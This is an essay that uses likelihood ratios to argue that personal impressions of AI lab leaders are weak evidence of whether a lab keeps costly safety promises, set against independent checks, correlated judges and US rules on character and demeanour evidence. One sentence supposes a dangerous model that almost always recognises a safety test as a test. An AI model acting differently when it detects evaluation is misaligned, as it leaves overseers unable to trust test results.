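A company promises to hold back its next model until outsiders have tested it, although waiting will cost it sales. If its leaders are sincere, it keeps the promise with probability 0.6, since rivals or investors may still push sincere leaders into breaking it. If they are not, the probability is 0.3, because keeping a promise sometimes suits cynical people too. An observer who knows nothing about the leaders thinks them as likely to be sincere as not, so the chance that the company keeps its promise is

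0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45%

The observer then meets the leaders and finds them honest. This moves the odds of sincerity from 1 to 1.15, or from 50% to 53.5%, and the chance becomes

0.535 × 0.6 + 0.465 × 0.3 ≈ 46%

The visit changes the estimate so little because it is weak evidence of sincerity, and sincerity only partly determines what the company does. The impression has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04 as evidence that the company will keep its promise. Even an observer who was certain that the leaders were sincere could put the chance of the company keeping it no higher than 60%.

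Now suppose that, instead of a visit, outside engineers check whether the company has hired the testers, given them access and left time for them in the release schedule. A good result is three times as likely if the company is going to keep its promise. The odds become

0.45 / 0.55 × 3 ≈ 2.45

which is a probability of about 71%. The check is worth more than certainty about the leaders' sincerity because it can also detect the pressures that make sincere people break promises.

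If the observer has both the good result and the good impression, the chance is about 72%. With the good result and certainty that the leaders are sincere, it would be 82%. Perfect knowledge of the leaders' character would therefore be valuable, but a visit doesn't provide it.

A bad result from the check also changes the estimate more than a bad impression does. If 75% of companies that will keep their promise pass the check, and 25% of the others do, a failure lowers the chance that a company will keep its promise from 45% to 21%. An impression of dishonesty lowers it from 45% to 44%.

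The advantage depends on the quality of the check. A good result would raise the chance only to 55% with the ratio of 1.5 estimated for Gujarat's old pollution audits, but to 85% with the reformed audits' ratio of 7. A safety test that a dangerous model almost always recognises as a test, with a ratio of 1.03, would leave the chance just under 46%, no better than the visit.

### Ten visitors to the same lab

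Ten independent impressions of the leaders, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 4, raise the probability that the leaders are sincere to 80%. The chance that the company keeps its promise rises to 54%, which is still well below the chance after one good check.

Ten visitors to the same lab are rarely independent, though, especially if the company introduces them all to the same two charming executives. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, proved that a group of sources whose errors are related is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula. If J judges all correlate with one another at ρ, they are worth

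J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.6, ten visitors are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. The table applies the formula to the promise, on the assumption that every visitor comes away with the same mildly good impression.

| Correlation between visitors | Independent visitors that ten are worth | Chance of a kept promise after ten visits | After a hundred visits |
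|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 54% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 50% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 46% | 46% |

If the errors in visitors' impressions have a correlation of ρ, then any number of visitors can provide no more evidence than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 1.7 independent visitors. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

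Correlations this high are common among experts. In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Studies in medicine have found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic modelling 0.82 to 0.96. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so these figures may overstate how correlated their errors are. That is less true of impressions of honesty, which track the truth so weakly that when visitors strongly agree about someone, most of the agreement must come from something else, such as the person's charm.

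In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, agreement between judges depends most on how strongly the cues they use are correlated. Confidence, fluency and warmth often occur together in the people companies choose to represent them. So a visitor who trusts fluent people and another who trusts warm people may reach the same verdict on an executive, even if they never discuss it.

Broomell and Budescu also cite Robin Hogarth's finding that adding a judge who lowers the group's average correlation is better than adding the best individual judge. An observer who has heard from ten visitors should therefore prefer a former employee or a supplier to an eleventh visitor, even if that visitor has a reputation for reading people well.

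Visitors' information may also overlap only in part, a problem that *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses for experts who share some of their data. Suppose two visitors each talk to two executives, and one executive talks to both. They have met three people in total, so their impressions multiply to at most 1.15³, or about 1.5. Counting the shared executive twice would give 1.15⁴, or about 1.7. Counting distinct staff members rather than visitors avoids the worst of this error, but it doesn't remove the correlation between staff who all passed the same selective hiring.

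### What an impression adds to a known record

Better evidence can make an impression redundant. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relationship screening off, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates it with a barometer. A fall in air pressure makes the mercury drop and also brings a storm, so a dropping barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming. But someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the barometer. In general, C screens off A from E when

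P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

which means that E is just as probable given both A and C as it is given C alone.

In the promise example, the leaders' sincerity plays the same role as the air pressure. It makes them a little more likely to seem honest and the company more likely to keep its promises. An observer who knew they were sincere would put the chance of the company keeping its promise at 60%, however they came across in a meeting.

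An impression of a lab's staff also becomes redundant once the lab's conduct is known. In May 2024, a visitor's trust in OpenAI's staff was some evidence about whether the company would publish GPT-4o's risk scores by category. By August the scores were public, so the visitor's trust was no longer evidence on that question.

An impression can help predict whether a company will keep its next promise, but it adds less as the record grows. After the company in the example has kept one promise, its leaders are 67% likely to be sincere, and the chance that it keeps a similar second promise is 50%. A good impression raises that chance to 51%. After five kept promises the chance is 59%, and a good impression adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. By then a real observer would also suspect that the assumed 60% chance of sincere leaders keeping a promise was too low, because the company has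 shown that it can withstand pressure.

A lab's record makes a personal impression redundant only if it covers what the impression reveals. When a lab appoints a new head of safety, its record reflects someone else's decisions. A specialist who talks to the new head and finds that they don't understand the tests has learned something the record could not have shown.

### Companies where one person decides

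Leaders' character matters more in some companies than in others. The next table compares three companies, each with a 45% chance of keeping its promise before we consider any evidence. In the first, investors, rivals and committees largely determine the outcome, so sincerity raises the chance only from 40% to 50%. The second is the original example. The third is a small company where one leader decides everything, so the chance is 85% if that leader is sincere and 5% if not.

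| Company | After one visit (ratio 1.15) | After much better evidence of sincerity (ratio 3) | Certainty of sincerity | Good result from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pressures settle most of it | 45.3% | 47.5% | 50% | 71% |
| Original example | 46.0% | 52.5% | 60% | 71% |
| One leader decides | 47.8% | 65% | 85% | 71% |

In the small company, an observer who knew the leader well would do better than one who relied on the check. A ratio of 3 is about what Connelly and Ones's figures imply for the averaged ratings of many people who know someone well, though those ratings were used to predict students' grades. Anyone dealing with such a company has good reason to call the leader's former colleagues, but a single visit is still weak evidence.

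Nobody could overrule a dishonest founder at Theranos, where Elizabeth Holmes held over 99% of the votes, or at FTX. Judging the founder therefore mattered most at companies like these, where a mistake would do the most harm.

An impression of a frontier lab's chief executive is better evidence about decisions the executive can make alone than about decisions that need other people's agreement. For example, a chief executive may be free to decide how candidly to answer a journalist, but may need the agreement of the board, the largest investors and hundreds of engineers to give up a year's revenue.

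The 50% starting point for sincerity gives the impression more influence, because evidence most strongly moves a probability near the middle of its range. If the observer already thinks it 90% likely that the leaders are sincere, a good impression raises the chance in the original example from 57.0% to 57.4%.

### Character and demeanour in court

US courts also have to decide how far a judgment of a person may count as evidence of what that person did. The law restricts evidence of character but lets jurors rely on demeanour (how someone looks and behaves in court).

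Rule 404 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023) generally bars lawyers from using a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. For example, a company sued for negligence cannot defend itself by calling witnesses to say that its manager is a careful person. The main exceptions let criminal defendants offer evidence of their own good character and let lawyers question a witness's truthfulness.

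The drafters' notes quote a California commission as saying that character evidence "is of slight probative value and may be very prejudicial". The commission said it distracts jurors from what happened and lets them "reward the good man" regardless of the facts. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court wrote that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character because it is said to "weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant.

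Rule 406, by contrast, admits evidence of a person's habit or an organisation's routine practice. The notes to the rule quote a legal textbook that defines a habit as a regular response to a repeated, specific situation, such as always taking a certain staircase two steps at a time. Courts look at the number of instances and how uniform they are. In *Levin v. United States*, an appeal court agreed that testimony about a man's religious habits should be excluded. The defence had offered it to suggest that he was at home observing the Sabbath rather than stealing, but the court doubted that religious observance was regular enough to count as a habit.

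The same distinction is useful for AI labs. "They are careful people" describes character. If a lab had published a risk assessment on the day it released each of its last 12 models, that would be a routine practice, and a much better guide to what it would do at the thirteenth release. But no lab has made a habit of stopping when that requires a great sacrifice. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's 11-day pause are too few, and too different from each other, to show how either company would respond to a danger that required a year's delay.

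Rule 405 also allows evidence of specific things a person has done when character is itself the question, as in a lawsuit over lending a car to an incompetent driver. The drafters considered this the most convincing proof of character, but limited its use in other cases because it can take up time and prejudice or confuse jurors. An outsider studying a lab has more time than a jury and can ask for specific incidents first. With the court's permission, the opposing lawyer can also ask a character witness about such incidents. MacAskill told Musk "Very much so!", but Musk would have learned more by asking what Bankman-Fried's former colleagues said about him.

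Courts are much less cautious about demeanour. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for civil juries in the western United States, tells jurors they may consider a witness's "manner while testifying". It also lists the witness's memory, bias and interest in the outcome, and whether other evidence contradicts the testimony, but does not tell jurors that manner is the weakest of these clues. The instruction warns that the weight of evidence does not necessarily depend on the number of witnesses, and the same caution applies to the impressions of ten visitors to a lab.

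Appeal courts defer to trial judges on credibility partly because, as the Supreme Court put it in 1985, only the trial judge can observe a witness's demeanour and tone of voice. Wellborn notes in *Demeanor* that several legal rules assume that seeing a witness is useful. The experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled give this assumption little support, since participants did about as well with a transcript. The assumption may matter a great deal. In *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor* (2017), a judge with experience of hundreds of federal jury trials writes that the verdict in virtually every case depends on the perceived accuracy of witnesses' memory and demeanour.

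*Judging Demeanor* (Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr, 2025) argues that demeanour lets in the character evidence that Rule 404 excludes, because jurors decide whether a defendant looks like a criminal. It opens with Carlos Ruiz and Yaritza Delacruz, whom a Massachusetts court tried together for heroin trafficking. Neither testified. The jurors asked whether they could consider the defendants' body language, and the judge replied that it was not evidence but that they could consider what they had observed. An hour later they convicted Ruiz and acquitted Delacruz, and nobody can tell how much his manner contributed to the verdict.

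In two other cases, prosecutors treated opposite demeanours as signs of guilt. In *United States v. Mendoza*, the prosecutor asked jurors whether they would be as calm as the defendant if they were in his seat. In *United States v. Zemlyansky*, the prosecutor invited jurors to infer guilt from the defendant's crying. Both appeal courts criticised the remarks but let the convictions stand. If calm and tears both suggest guilt, demeanour cannot help to tell the guilty from the innocent.

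Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr propose a new Rule 404(c), under which a defendant's demeanour would not be evidence except for narrow purposes, such as settling a dispute about identity. They also want judges to warn jurors that assumptions based on appearance are often inaccurate and can reflect stereotypes. They would still let jurors see the defendant, partly because seeing the person can make jurors more careful in making a moral judgment.

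Only part of their argument applies to AI labs. A criminal court protects defendants from unfair punishment, and may rightly give up some accuracy to do so. An outsider owes a company no such protection and can use any evidence that improves the estimate. Their argument about accuracy still applies, and they cite research suggesting that people judge one another especially badly across cultural and racial lines. A visitor may trust lab staff partly because they talk and dress like the visitor's friends.

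The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seemed likely to depend on such judgments. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), the judge said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer told jurors OpenAI could not win if they did not trust Altman. OpenAI's lawyer answered that documents and other witnesses supported Altman, and that none supported Musk. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to choose whom to believe. The judge accepted their finding.

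### Invented numbers and discarded information

Nobody can measure how often sincere leaders keep costly promises, so it is fair to ask whether 0.6 and 0.3 merely make guesses look scientific. The main result doesn't depend on them. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of r can raise a probability by at most

(√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

An impression with a likelihood ratio (r) of 1.15 can shift an observer's estimate of the probability that a lab will act safely by at most 3.5 percentage points. For r = 3, the limit is 27 points. These limits hold whatever the observer believed beforehand, and even if character completely determined conduct. People who think their impression of a lab's leaders should count for much more than 3.5 points must therefore argue that 1.15 is too low for them. Someone who has worked closely with the leaders for years may have a good argument. Someone who had dinner with them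 probably doesn't. Any facts learned at the dinner, such as that the company had not yet hired its testers, are separate evidence with their own ratio.

On the other hand, leaving impressions out may waste information. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, holds that decisions under uncertainty should use all the available information and account for any dependence between sources. He is right in principle. Similarly, Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence counts evidence as relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. The drafters' notes add that "A brick is not a wall," meaning that one piece of evidence need not prove a case by itself.

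The case for leaving impressions out is that people give them too much weight. In the original example, the correct answer is 46%, and an observer who ignores a good impression says 45%, which is one percentage point too low. An observer who treats the impression as though its ratio were 10, and assumes that sincere leaders keep 90% of their promises, says 85%, which is 39 points too high. The error can be even larger if the impression also leads the observer to give better evidence less weight.

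The average benefit of using the impression correctly is also tiny. Squared error is a standard way to score probability forecasts. Over many companies like the one in the example, using the independent check correctly would reduce an observer's expected squared error by about 25%, compared with about 0.06% for using impressions correctly.

A visitor can keep the small benefit of a personal impression without risking a large error. Before the visit, they can write down an estimate of the lab's safety based on everything else they know, and decide how far a good or bad impression may move it. Jurors cannot do this, because they watch the defendant while they hear the evidence. A visitor who comes away uneasy can also look for documents or former employees that might explain the unease, and then give weight to what they find.
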